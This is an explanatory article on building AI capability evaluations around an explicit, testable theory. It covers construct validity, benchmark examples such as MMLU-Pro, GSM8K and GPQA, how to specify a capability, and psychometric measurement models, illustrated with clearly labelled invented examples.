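# How to Design AI Evaluations Around an Explicit, Testable Theory of a Capability

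## What does it mean to base an evaluation on a theory of a capability?

An AI evaluation is a procedure for finding out what an AI system can do. Most evaluations of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Its users run a model on the set and report the percentage of correct answers. Companies quote these percentages when they release a new model, and researchers use them to show that one method works better than another.

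An evaluation score describes a model's answers to one set of questions. Most people who read it want to know something broader, such as whether the model can reason or how it would do on new problems. These are questions about a *capability*, meaning what a system can do under stated conditions. Inferring a capability from a score requires assumptions about what the capability is and how it affects test results. A *theory of a capability* makes those assumptions explicit. It is an account of what the capability is, what the capability depends on, and which test results to expect. Basing an evaluation on such a theory means writing the theory down first, building the test to fit it, and then checking the theory against the results.

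The approach comes from educational and psychological testing, where examiners have long had to judge what a student knows from a few dozen answers. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea of construct validity in 1955. Since 1966, three American associations, including the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), have jointly published standards for testing, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. NCME's *Assessment Glossary* includes drawing inferences in its definition of "assessment". Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, finds that researchers who test language models have largely ignored the standards of human testing and are only gradually becoming aware of them.

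### Why a score is an inference

For some AI systems, the inference is short. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Jo and Wilson (2026) give the example of a program that screens patients for a rare disease. Its purpose is clear. It should flag the patients who have the disease, and no others, in the population where doctors will use it. That purpose determines the metric. If 10 patients in 1,000 have the disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate but misses every case. Evaluators therefore use recall (the share of sick patients whom the program flags) and precision (the share of flagged patients who are sick).

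A general-purpose language model has no single job of this kind, and an evaluator can learn much less from a general benchmark. For example, *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark designed to test language understanding and reasoning. It has 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law, physics and psychology, and most of the questions offer ten options. The best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered 72.6% of them correctly. Experts then reviewed 120 of its wrong answers, chosen at random, and attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge, 12% to calculation errors and 4% to misreading the question. Most of the rest were other failures, such as not choosing any option, and a few were errors in the benchmark's own labels.

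The experts looked at one model's mistakes and relied on their own judgement, so the exact shares would probably differ for another model. Still, the review makes it hard to say what a point on MMLU-Pro measures. A model could gain the same five points by learning more law or by making fewer arithmetic errors.

For example, Wang and colleagues published similar overall scores for two models with very different strengths. Llama-2-70B, a general model, scored 37.5% overall, and InternMath-20B-Plus, a model built for mathematics, scored 37.1%. On the mathematics questions, Llama scored 26.8% and InternMath scored 56.1%. On history, Llama scored 45.9% and InternMath scored 20.5%. Someone who wanted help with algebra, or with the causes of a war, would learn almost nothing from the overall scores about which model to use.

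Before MMLU-Pro, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticised this habit in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, objecting that researchers treated a few influential datasets as measures of general ability in vision or language, when any dataset is finite and specific. Freiesleben worries that people who hear that a model can "reason" take the word in its human sense, and assume that the model has the other abilities that usually go with reasoning in people.

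### The basic terms

Testing specialists call a property such as reasoning a *construct*, which is something that evaluators can't observe directly and must infer from behaviour. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts height, which can be measured with a tape measure, with mathematical reasoning, which researchers must infer from answers to problems. An *item* is one question or task in an evaluation, such as a ten-option physics question in MMLU-Pro.

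*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, to show how a capability, a task and a metric fit together. GSM8K aims to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the correct one.

A *measurement model* is the equation and assumptions that link the capability to the scores on items. The simplest is the plain average, which gives easy and hard items the same weight. In another model, success on a hard item might count as stronger evidence of ability, so two systems could be rated differently even though they got the same number of items right.

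An *estimand* is the exact quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. "Accuracy on MMLU-Pro" doesn't fully specify one. GPT-4o scored 72.6% when prompted to reason step by step and 53.5% when it had to answer directly. Both figures are correct, but they estimate different quantities. To name an estimand, an evaluator has to specify whether the model reasons step by step or answers directly, and whether the number covers only the benchmark's 12,032 questions or a wider set of similar questions.

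*Reliability* is the consistency of scores across repeated measurements. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026), a chapter in a standard handbook, treats a test taker's score as one draw from all the scores that person might get on equivalent versions of the test. The test is reliable if those scores would be close together. Wang and colleagues similarly ran models on MMLU-Pro under 24 different prompts. Scores generally varied by about 2 percentage points, compared with 4 to 5 on MMLU, the older benchmark that MMLU-Pro extends, so MMLU-Pro is more reliable by that measure.

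*Construct validity* is the degree to which scores support claims about the intended construct, and a reliable test can lack it. For example, a model that has memorised the answers to a set of mathematics problems will get the same high score every time, but that score will be weak evidence of its ability to reason. Something similar seems to have happened with GSM8K. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which models did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, and they think the original questions had probably entered the training data.

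Showing that an evaluation is valid takes argument as well as numbers. Wang and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting raises GPT-4o's score by 19 percentage points on MMLU-Pro but only 1.5 on MMLU, and they take this as a sign that their benchmark, MMLU-Pro, demands deeper reasoning. Their argument relies on a small theory of reasoning, which predicts that a model will do better on problems that need reasoning when it can write its reasoning out. The prediction is sensible and the data fit it. But writing out the steps also helps with long calculations, so the gain alone can't show whether the benchmark demands more reasoning or just more arithmetic. A fuller theory would have to name a result that we would expect in one case but not the other.

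### The theory inside an average

Jo and Wilson argue that an evaluator who treats accuracy as capability has already assumed a theory, usually without stating it. Average accuracy can measure capability only if every item is equally informative about it and the model's mistakes are random, meaning that they cancel out over many items and are unrelated to how capable the model is. These assumptions belong to classical test theory, which was developed in the early twentieth century for testing people. Jo and Wilson find that nearly all current AI evaluations rely on them. They also doubt that the assumptions suit AI systems, because just rewording a question can push a model's answers in a consistent direction, and such errors need not cancel out.

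The argument concerns claims about capability. Someone who reports only that GPT-4o chose the right option on 72.6% of MMLU-Pro's questions, under a given prompt and scoring rule, has described a set of answers and needs no theory to do so. The theory enters when that person goes on to call GPT-4o a better reasoner than GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 63.7%. In practice people nearly always do go on. (Whether someone who wants only a ranking or a forecast can manage without a theory is a separate dispute.)

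Leaving the theory behind an evaluation unstated can do harm because reasonable theories can lead to different conclusions. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks and scored the answers in two ways, by plain accuracy and with a measurement model that accounts for the difficulty of each question. Both methods ranked the models in much the same order, so the choice between them should matter little to anyone who needs only a ranking. But they differed on how able a model was. One of Alibaba's Qwen models was equally accurate on a task about word categories and a task about sarcasm, but its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were easier. Jo and Wilson argue that accuracy and estimated ability mean different things, without saying that either is the true measure. They also argue that readers can't tell what a number means unless they know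 which theory lies behind it.

### How common the gap is

The best evidence on how benchmark developers handle this comes from a review by Bean and colleagues. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then checked those by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. In a trial on 50 papers, the automatic screening found eight of the nine that a human reader would have kept, so the review probably missed some benchmarks, but not a large share.

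One reviewer coded each paper with a long questionnaire about what the benchmark measures, how it does so and what its developers claim. A second reviewer independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. The table gives the most relevant answers and the agreement between the two reviewers, measured by kappa. Kappa corrects for chance, so 0 means the reviewers agreed no more than they would have by guessing, and 1 means they agreed perfectly.

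| What reviewers looked for | Share of papers | Reviewers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% | 53.7% | 0.073 |
| A contested definition | 47.8% of those with a definition | 48.8% | 0.317 |
| Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | 53.7% | 0.305 |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | no figure | no figure |

At face value, most developers define what they are measuring, but other researchers would dispute nearly half of the definitions. Multiplying these shares gives only about 41% of benchmarks with a definition that is both stated and widely accepted. Little more than half of the benchmarks come with any evidence that they measure what they should. Five out of six papers include no statistics to help readers judge whether a gap between two models is more than chance.

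The agreement figures are a reason for some caution. Mean kappa across all 30 questions that Bean and colleagues checked was 0.524, which they describe as moderate. On whether a paper defines what it measures, the reviewers agreed only slightly more often than two coin flips would, and less often than the roughly 66% expected if each had said "yes" at random 78% of the time. The true share could therefore be well above or below 78.2%. The 16.0% has no agreement figure, but it is low enough that a fair amount of miscoding would not change the conclusion.

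If two experts can read the same paper and disagree about whether it contains a definition, any definition it contains is probably not precise enough to build a test on. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so readers can learn little from it about how the leading AI developers test their models today.

### The order of work

The running example is an invented evaluation. An evaluator writes a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems to find out how well language models handle problems of this kind. All the numbers in the example are also invented.

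An evaluation that starts from a theory proceeds in this order:

1. Specify the capability. The evaluator says what counts as part of it and what does not, and which results the theory predicts. For word problems, one decision is whether reading a long and wordy story belongs to the skill or gets in its way.
2. Choose the measurement model that links the capability to the scores.
3. Fix the conditions, such as the prompt, the tools and the computing budget. This has to happen before any results come in, because afterwards it is too easy to settle on the conditions that gave the most pleasing score.
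4. Check the items and the scoring. A wrong answer key or an ambiguous question lowers the score of a model that did nothing wrong.
5. Test the theory against the data. If the theory says that extra steps make a problem harder, and models do just as well on long problems as on short ones, then something in the theory or the test needs to change.
6. Report the result together with the choices behind it, for which Jo and Wilson offer a template that they call an Evaluation Card.

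## How should the target capability be specified?

Most evaluations start from a loose word such as "reasoning". Specifying the capability means replacing that word with a definition precise enough for two people to agree independently on which tasks it covers and which results would be surprising. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) break this work into stages, adapting a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001.

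### From a loose word to a number

The framework has four levels:

- The *background concept* is everything that people mean by the word.
- The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, which explains how the concept shows up in things that an evaluator can observe.
- The *measurement instruments* are the tools and procedures that produce the numbers, such as scoring rules and instructions for human raters.
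- The *measurements* are the numbers themselves.

Wallach and colleagues work through the example of measuring how much of a system's output demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". They first narrow it to a few groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and borrow a definition from earlier research. The definition covers text that dehumanises or offends people, or threatens their sense of security or dignity. They still can't tell from this definition what to look for in a sentence, so they turn to research on demeaning language and list specific patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The concept is systematized once they have defined a count for each pattern and a rule for combining the counts, in this case by adding them up. They wait until then to decide who should do the counting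 and what instructions to give.

Keeping the definition separate from the instruments lets people object to the definition without understanding the software. In the example, a colleague might notice that the list of patterns leaves out slurs. A person with a disability might add that being called "inspirational" can be demeaning. More careful counting would fix neither problem, because both are in the definition. A bug that drops one pattern from the total is a problem with the instrument, and debating the definition would not reveal it. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes both kinds of fault as slippage between the levels.

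According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. In mathematics, for example, MATH's developers relate their set of competition problems to "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath's developers, whose problems are much harder, have in mind what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Benchmark developers usually indicate what they score, such as final answers or individual reasoning steps, but they rarely give a full definition of mathematical reasoning that explains why those scores would reveal it. Without one, it is hard to notice when the scores depend on something else. Wallach and colleagues cite a study in which results on some mathematical tasks were related to how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data.

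### What the claim is about

How much of this work an evaluator needs to do depends on what they want to claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) distinguishes claims about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, from claims about a *criterion*. An evaluator can measure a criterion directly, for example as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook.

Salaudeen and colleagues' main case study is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question. A system based on GPT-4 scored 39% in the original 2023 tests. Salaudeen and colleagues consider three claims someone might base on a high GPQA score.

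The narrowest claim is that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences. This is a claim about a criterion, which GPQA measures directly. The evaluator doesn't need a theory of scientific reasoning, but does have to show that the questions cover the three fields fairly and that the result holds for similar questions elsewhere.

A broader claim is that a model can answer graduate-level questions in specialised scientific fields. This claim is still about a criterion, but a different one from the criterion GPQA measures, because it includes medicine, engineering and questions without answer options. The evaluator therefore needs evidence that GPQA scores predict success on those other questions, such as a comparison of GPQA scores with results on real graduate exams.

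The broadest claim, that the model has a general ability to reason, is a claim about a construct. To support it, an evaluator would have to show that GPQA scores correlate with scores on other tests of reasoning and don't simply reflect memorised knowledge. Salaudeen and colleagues find neither kind of evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA. The gap between experts and outsiders counts somewhat against the claim, because both groups could presumably reason well, so the gap probably comes mostly from specialist knowledge.

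The same score can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. An evaluator building a new test can decide on the claim first and write items to support it, as Wallach and colleagues recommend. Someone who only has a published score can work backwards to the broadest claim it supports, as Salaudeen and colleagues also allow.

### What it means to have a capability

Even when a task is well defined, the claim that a system "can" do it is ambiguous. Language models often give different answers when asked the same question again, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.

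*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical model that attempts each of ten tasks four times. In one scenario, the model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. In another, it solves nine tasks at least once but none on all four attempts. The first scenario gives 24 successes in 40 attempts, or 60%, and the second could give the same average if the nine tasks had 24 successes between them. In the first scenario, the model can do six tasks whether "can do" means "succeeds at least once" or "succeeds every time". In the second, it can do nine tasks if one success is enough and none if it must succeed every time.

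*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. It reports the average success rate, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in three runs (the "capability ceiling"), and the share it solves in all three (the "reliability floor").

A weakness of the ceiling is that it rises with the number of attempts. A program that picks at random from ten options has an 88% chance of being right at least once in 20 tries. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) guards against such lucky guesses by counting a task as feasible only if the probability of success exceeds zero by a set margin. Still, the best attempt is sometimes what matters. A model that usually fails to help design a weapon is still a concern if it occasionally succeeds. Bean and colleagues mention a set of tests in which the highest scores came from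 answers the model was unlikely to give, which showed that it could solve the tasks but seldom would.

A third answer is that a system has a capability if it would succeed when it tried, under suitable conditions. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin develop this answer in the most detail in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts their definition.

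Harding and Sharadin start from a view they think most machine learning researchers hold, that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing each next word. This view rightly allows that a capable model can fail because of a bad prompt. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) warn in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that evaluators often overlook such obstacles and wrongly conclude that the model lacks the competence.

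But on this view, a model also gets credit for answers that are correct by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model replies "57", which is correct, but it hasn't done the addition. Memorised answers raise the same problem.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add the condition that the model tries, so a model is able to do a task if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds *whenever it tries*. By "tries" they mean only that doing the task is the best explanation of the model's output, and they don't assume that models have intentions. To test for trying, they suggest that an evaluator change the question in a way that matters, such as replacing 23 with 24, and check that the answer changes. The evaluator then changes something that doesn't matter, such as writing "the sum of 23 and 34", and checks that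 the answer stays the same. The model that was told to say 57 fails the first check. A model that passes both checks but gets the sum wrong has tried and failed.

To evaluate a model in this way, a researcher runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test, and measures how often the rest are correct. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin advise fixing the test in advance and being cautious when only a few outputs pass it.

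They also raise an objection to their own account. If a company trained a model so that no prompt could ever get it to try to write hate speech, most people would say the training had removed the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, so the account seems to imply that it still has the ability. They suggest a repair from the philosophy of action, under which a model has an ability only if some action is actually available to it that would usually lead to success if the model tried it. For a language model, they propose measuring how available an action is by the probability that the model produces the right kind of text.

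The repair handles the imagined case but makes the account harder to apply. An evaluator must decide what probability is high enough, and no one can check every prompt to confirm that a model never tries. These problems hardly matter for arithmetic, because models rarely refuse to add, but they matter much more for dangerous capabilities, where a model that never tries in testing might try later if someone finds a new prompt or retrains it.

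Which of these three meanings is right depends on the purpose. Success on most attempts suits someone who will rely on the system every day, and success on the best attempt suits someone looking for dangers. The conditional meaning is the most useful for explaining a failure, because it separates a model that can't do a task from one that was doing something else.

### What a specification has to fix

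A specification has to settle seven things before anyone writes a question:

- The population of tasks that the result is supposed to cover. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A high AIME score is therefore weak evidence about the same kinds of problem with larger numbers.
- What belongs to the capability and what doesn't. When people disagree about a word, it can help to rule things out, for example by stating that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.
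- The sub-skills involved and how they depend on each other. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, compares a model's success on a step in three situations: when it works alone, when it receives correct answers to the earlier steps, and when it receives wrong ones. The comparison helps to separate failure at the step itself from mistakes that the model carried over.
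- The tools and help that the system may use. A calculator, a worked example or a hint can each change which skill a problem requires.
- The success threshold, including whether it applies to a typical attempt or the best one. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that even a perfect measurement can lead to a false claim if the pass mark doesn't fit the use.
- The intended use. An error rate that is tolerable in film recommendations may be unacceptable in criminal justice. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) observes that many organisations have to rely on ready-made tests, which rarely address the questions they care about most.
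- The results that would count against the theory. Without these, an evaluator can explain away any outcome.

### How well GSM8K specifies its target

GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school word problems, is a good test case for these requirements. Bean and colleagues chose it to demonstrate their own recommendations because it is widely used and follows many of them.

Its developers describe the problems as grade-school mathematics that needs only basic arithmetic, and as useful for probing "informal reasoning ability". Bean and colleagues approve of this description because it names both the task and the ability the task is meant to measure. But the developers also attribute the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and a single score can't show how much each contributes. Bean and colleagues recommend rating how much of each skill every problem requires.

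The problems also involve a third skill, calculation. The developers saw that this could distort the results and gave their own model a calculator. Since the calculator isn't part of the benchmark, other researchers can run the same questions without one and get scores that aren't comparable. Bean and colleagues would prefer a fix built into the benchmark, such as letting a model answer with an expression like 6 × 4 − 9 that the scoring program evaluates.

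Bean and colleagues also find that GSM8K's developers did not analyse the model's errors. Other researchers later sorted mistakes on the benchmark into types and used the results to improve their models. Such an analysis could also have shown whether models were failing at reasoning or at something else.

They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but that its developers should have been clearer about how such questions relate to logical reasoning in general. Wallach and colleagues are more critical, and include GSM8K among the benchmarks that lack a fully systematized concept. The two judgements are compatible. GSM8K measures success on grade-school questions fairly directly, and that success is close to a criterion. Logical reasoning is a construct, so a claim about it needs the definition that Wallach and colleagues find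 missing.

### A specification for the invented evaluation

The evaluator in the running example wants to avoid mixing skills in this way. Their theory is that word problems get harder as they require more *dependent steps*, which are calculations that each need the result of the one before. Reading difficulty and number size could also make problems harder, so the evaluator keeps both low.

Here is a problem with three dependent steps. Ana has 6 boxes with 4 pencils in each. She gives away 9 pencils and shares the rest equally among 3 friends. How many pencils does each friend get? The solver has to find 24, then 15, then 5, and each step after the first uses the previous result.

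Now suppose Ana has 6 boxes of 4 pencils, Ben has 3 boxes of 5, and the question is how many pencils they have together. This also takes three calculations, but the two multiplications don't depend on each other, so the longest chain has only two steps. Specifying only "three-step problems" would treat the two problems as equivalent.

The table gives the full specification. Its details and numbers are invented.

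| What to fix | The evaluator's decision |
|---|---|
| Claim | How well a system can carry out a chain of dependent arithmetic steps described in words. This is a claim about a construct. |
| Population of tasks | English word problems that form a single chain of two or more steps, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Claims stop at the longest chain tested. |
| Included | Working out which calculation comes next, and carrying each result forward correctly. |
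| Excluded | Reading long or confusing stories, calculating with large numbers, specialist knowledge, and recalling a memorised answer. |
| How to keep other difficulties low | Short sentences, everyday words and no irrelevant details. Every number, including the results along the way, is a whole number below 100. |
| Sub-skills | Understanding one sentence, doing one calculation, and linking calculations. Separate one-step problems check the first two. |
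| Tools and help | The system may write out its working. It gets no calculator, code or hints. |
| Success threshold | At a given chain length, the system gives the correct final answer on more than half of its attempts. The evaluator reports refusals separately. |
| Intended use | Comparing systems and finding the chain length at which each begins to fail more often than it succeeds. The result does not certify a system for teaching or accounting. |

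Some of these decisions could reasonably have been different. A threshold of one half would be far too low for a homework tutor, but it suits an evaluator who wants to find where a system starts to break down. Someone choosing a tutor might also want wordy stories in the test, because children's homework contains them. Including them would bring the test closer to the intended use, but would make it harder to tell whether a failure came from the reading or from the chain of steps.

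The evaluator also writes down three results that would count against the theory:

1. Success does not fall as the chains get longer. This only counts if the problems are hard enough for the system to make mistakes. If a strong model solves everything, the evaluator needs longer chains before concluding anything.
2. Problems with the same number of calculations are equally hard whether or not the calculations depend on each other. The difficulty would then seem to come from the amount of arithmetic.
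3. Supplying correct results along the way does not help. If a system receives the results of the first three steps of a five-step problem, the theory predicts that it will do about as well as on a two-step problem.

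## Which statistical model links the capability to the scores?

The invented evaluation will produce a table with a row for each AI system, a column for each word problem, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for right or wrong. Truong and Koyejo (2025) call such a table a response matrix in their evaluation textbook, *AI Measurement Science*. To get from the table to a claim about how well each system handles a chain of dependent steps, the evaluator needs a measurement model. Testing specialists have developed four main families of these models, which represent a capability as an average, a position on a scale, a set of skills, or a set of skills that build on one another.

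### Classical test theory

The oldest and simplest family has the equation

X = T + E

where X is the score that a system gets on a test, T is its *true score*, meaning its average over endless equivalent versions of the test, and E is random error, which averages zero and has no relation to T. A plain percentage correct is an estimate of T.

This model works with a single system and a single test. If a system solves 70 of 100 problems drawn independently from a larger pool, its estimated true score is 70%, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. A system with a higher true score would solve a larger share of the problems on tests like this one.

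The restriction to "tests like this one" is the model's main weakness. If the evaluator replaces half the problems with problems that have longer chains, the true score will probably fall, even though the system hasn't changed. If two systems took different tests, their true scores aren't comparable.

### Item response theory

Item response theory separates the ability of the system from the difficulty of the problem. A common version for right-or-wrong answers is

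P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that the system solves the problem, θ (theta) is the system's ability, b is the problem's *difficulty*, and a is the problem's *discrimination*. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Ability is a *latent variable*, a quantity that evaluators estimate from scores because they can't observe it.

When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. Discrimination controls how quickly P changes on either side of that point. If a system's ability is one unit above the difficulty, it has a 62% chance of solving a problem with discrimination 0.5, 73% with discrimination 1, and 88% with discrimination 2. A problem with high discrimination therefore separates slightly stronger systems from slightly weaker ones, but only near its own difficulty, because nearly all systems far above that level succeed and nearly all systems far below it fail.

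Evaluators can extend the equation. For multiple-choice questions, Truong and Koyejo describe a version with a third item parameter, c, for guessing:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On a four-option question, c might be about 0.25, so even a very weak system has about a one-in-four chance of answering correctly. Jo and Wilson give a version in which θ is a list of several abilities and each question depends on them to different degrees.

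The single-ability version makes strong assumptions. One number must be enough to describe each system, each problem must have the same difficulty and discrimination for every system, and the chance of success must follow this particular S-shaped curve. The evaluator also needs problem-by-problem results from many systems, because the difficulties and discriminations usually have to be estimated from the same results as the abilities. If these assumptions hold, a higher θ means a better chance of success on every problem that measures the ability, including problems the system never attempted.

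### Two systems with the same score

Suppose the invented evaluation includes four problems that all have difficulty 0. Two have discrimination 0.5 and two have discrimination 2. System A solves only the first two, and system B solves only the last two. Both score 50%. (These numbers are invented, and the evaluator knows the difficulties and discriminations already.)

The usual estimate of ability is the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, the value of θ that makes the observed answers most probable. For system A, that probability is the chance of solving both low-discrimination problems multiplied by the chance of failing both high-discrimination ones. At θ = 0, each of the four chances is one half, so their product is 0.0625. At θ = −0.86, A has a 39% chance of solving each low-discrimination problem and a 15% chance of solving each high-discrimination one, so the probability of its answers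 is about 0.112. This is the maximum, so A's estimated ability is about −0.86. B failed the problems A solved and solved the ones A failed, so by symmetry its estimate is about +0.86.

The discriminations act as weights. The problems A solved have a total weight of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 out of a possible 5, and the problems B solved have 2 + 2 = 4. Failing a problem is stronger evidence of weakness when that problem sharply separates strong systems from weak ones.

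Four problems are still far too few to rank two systems. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.93, so the gap of 1.72 is only about 1.3 times its own standard error.

Now suppose that the evaluator gives all four problems the same discrimination. This is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and under it A and B both get an estimated ability of 0. The reason is visible in the probability of a whole set of answers, which Truong and Koyejo write out in a short proof. With discrimination 1, it equals

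exp(θS) × exp(−B) / D

where S is the number of problems solved, B is the sum of the difficulties of the solved problems, and D depends on θ and the difficulties but not on the answers. The answers and the ability meet only in the first factor, through S. Two systems that solve the same number of problems on the same test therefore get the same estimate, even if one solved the easy problems and the other solved the hard ones. Statisticians call the total score *sufficient* for ability, because the rest of the pattern adds no information about it.

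### Is unequal discrimination a fault or a fact?

Followers of Rasch treat equal discrimination as a requirement of good measurement. Their main argument is that without it, the size of one system's advantage over another depends on which problems the evaluator picked. Under the Rasch model, if one system's ability is one unit above another's, its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 2.7 times as high on every problem, whatever its difficulty. With unequal discriminations, the same gap multiplies the odds by 1.6 on the low-discrimination problems in the example and by 7.4 on the high-discrimination ones. The Rasch school would therefore remove problems that don't fit the model.

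Other specialists reply that a model should describe the data. Real test problems differ in how well they separate test takers, and removing those that don't fit the model discards information. Truong and Koyejo take a practical middle position by testing the fit and keeping the simpler model when it is adequate.

High discriminations also call for caution because of how AI systems are trained. A problem may separate systems sharply because the stronger ones reason better or because the newer ones saw the answer during training, and the equation gives it the same extra weight either way. System B's lead over system A is therefore only as credible as the evaluator's grounds for thinking that the two high-discrimination problems measure the intended skill.

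Truong and Koyejo also write that reporting plain accuracy is justified only if the Rasch model holds, whereas Jo and Wilson trace accuracy to classical test theory. These claims concern different estimands. Percentage correct is a reasonable estimate of the true score even when items vary in discrimination, and it loses information only when the evaluator uses it to estimate θ.

### Cognitive diagnostic models

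An evaluator who wants to improve a system may care less about its position on a scale than about which skill it lacks. In a cognitive diagnostic model, a system either has mastered each skill or hasn't. The evaluator also draws up a table, called a Q-matrix, showing which skills each problem requires. The chance of success is then

P = 1 − s if η = 1, and P = g if η = 0

The variable η (eta) is 1 when the system has the skills the problem requires, and 0 when it doesn't. The *slip probability*, s, is the chance that a system with those skills fails anyway. The *guess probability*, g, is the chance that a system without them succeeds, by luck or a shortcut.

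Two standard models compute η differently. Let m₁ be 1 if the system has mastered addition and 0 if it hasn't, and let m₂ be the same for subtraction. In the DINA model (the A stands for "and"), a problem requires every listed skill, so η = m₁ × m₂. In the DINO model (the O stands for "or"), any one listed skill is enough, so η = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂).

In an invented example, a problem lists both skills and has a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.2, and a system has mastered only addition. Under DINA, η = 1 × 0 = 0, so the system succeeds with probability 0.2. Under DINO, η = 1 − (0 × 1) = 1, so it succeeds with probability 0.9.

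The choice between DINA and DINO is a claim about how people or machines can solve the problem. Jo and Wilson's two-skill example, 3 + 4 − 1, seems to need both addition and subtraction. But if Ana has 9 pencils and needs 15, a solver can find the missing 6 either by subtracting or by adding until the total reaches 15. An evaluator can check the choice by giving ten problems like Ana's to a system that adds well but can't subtract. DINA predicts about two correct answers, and DINO predicts about nine.

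Diagnostic models require a correct Q-matrix and enough systems both with and without each skill to estimate the slips and guesses. The number of possible profiles doubles with each added skill, from 8 for three skills to 1,024 for ten. The models also simplify mastery by treating it as all or nothing, though a system may add small numbers reliably and large ones unreliably.

A higher score has no single meaning in this model. A system that has mastered more skills can do more, but the model does not rank a system that can only add against one that can only subtract.

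### Bayesian networks of skills

The skills in a diagnostic model can be a plain list. A Bayesian network adds arrows from each skill to the skills that depend on it, and from each skill to the problems that require it. The probability of any combination of skills and answers is a product:

P(skills and answers) = [product over skills of P(skill | its prerequisites)] × [product over problems of P(answer | the skills it needs)]

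The vertical bar means "given". Each factor involves only one skill or problem and whatever points directly to it, so the evaluator can specify the network piece by piece. After each answer, the evaluator can use the rules of probability to update the chance that the system has mastered each skill. Jo and Wilson note that tutoring software uses such networks to track what a student knows.

In the invented evaluation, linking calculations depends on being able to do a single calculation. Suppose the evaluator begins with a 50% chance that a system can do single calculations. If it can, there is a 60% chance that it can also link them, and if it can't, there is no chance. That puts the chance of linking at 30%. The system then solves a problem that requires linking, with a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.2 as before. The chance that it can link rises from 30% to 66%. The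 chance that it can do single calculations rises from 50% to 76%, although the evaluator never tested that skill separately. A wrong answer would have lowered it to 32%. (All these numbers are invented.)

The gain in efficiency depends on the arrows being right. Schoolchildren usually learn single calculations before long chains, but a language model learns from a huge mixture of text and may not acquire skills in that order. If some systems have the later skill without the earlier one, the network will wrongly assign them the earlier skill. The evaluator therefore needs evidence for each arrow and a source for the starting probabilities, as well as the answers.

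A higher number in this model means greater confidence that a system has mastered a skill. The rise to 76% doesn't mean the system has become better at calculating or will get 76% of calculations right.

### What the answers can pin down

The three latent models share an assumption called *local independence*. Once the evaluator knows a system's ability or skills, seeing its answer to one problem should not help predict its answer to another. This assumption let the evaluator multiply the four chances for system A. Jo and Wilson consider independent errors typical of AI systems, and a language model that starts each question afresh doesn't get tired or discouraged by an earlier failure.

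The assumption can still fail because of the problems themselves. If a system misreads a story that five questions refer to, it may get all five wrong for that one reason. The evaluator would then count one piece of evidence five times and report too small a standard error. Near-copies of a problem have the same effect, as do repeated runs of a system set to give the same answer every time.

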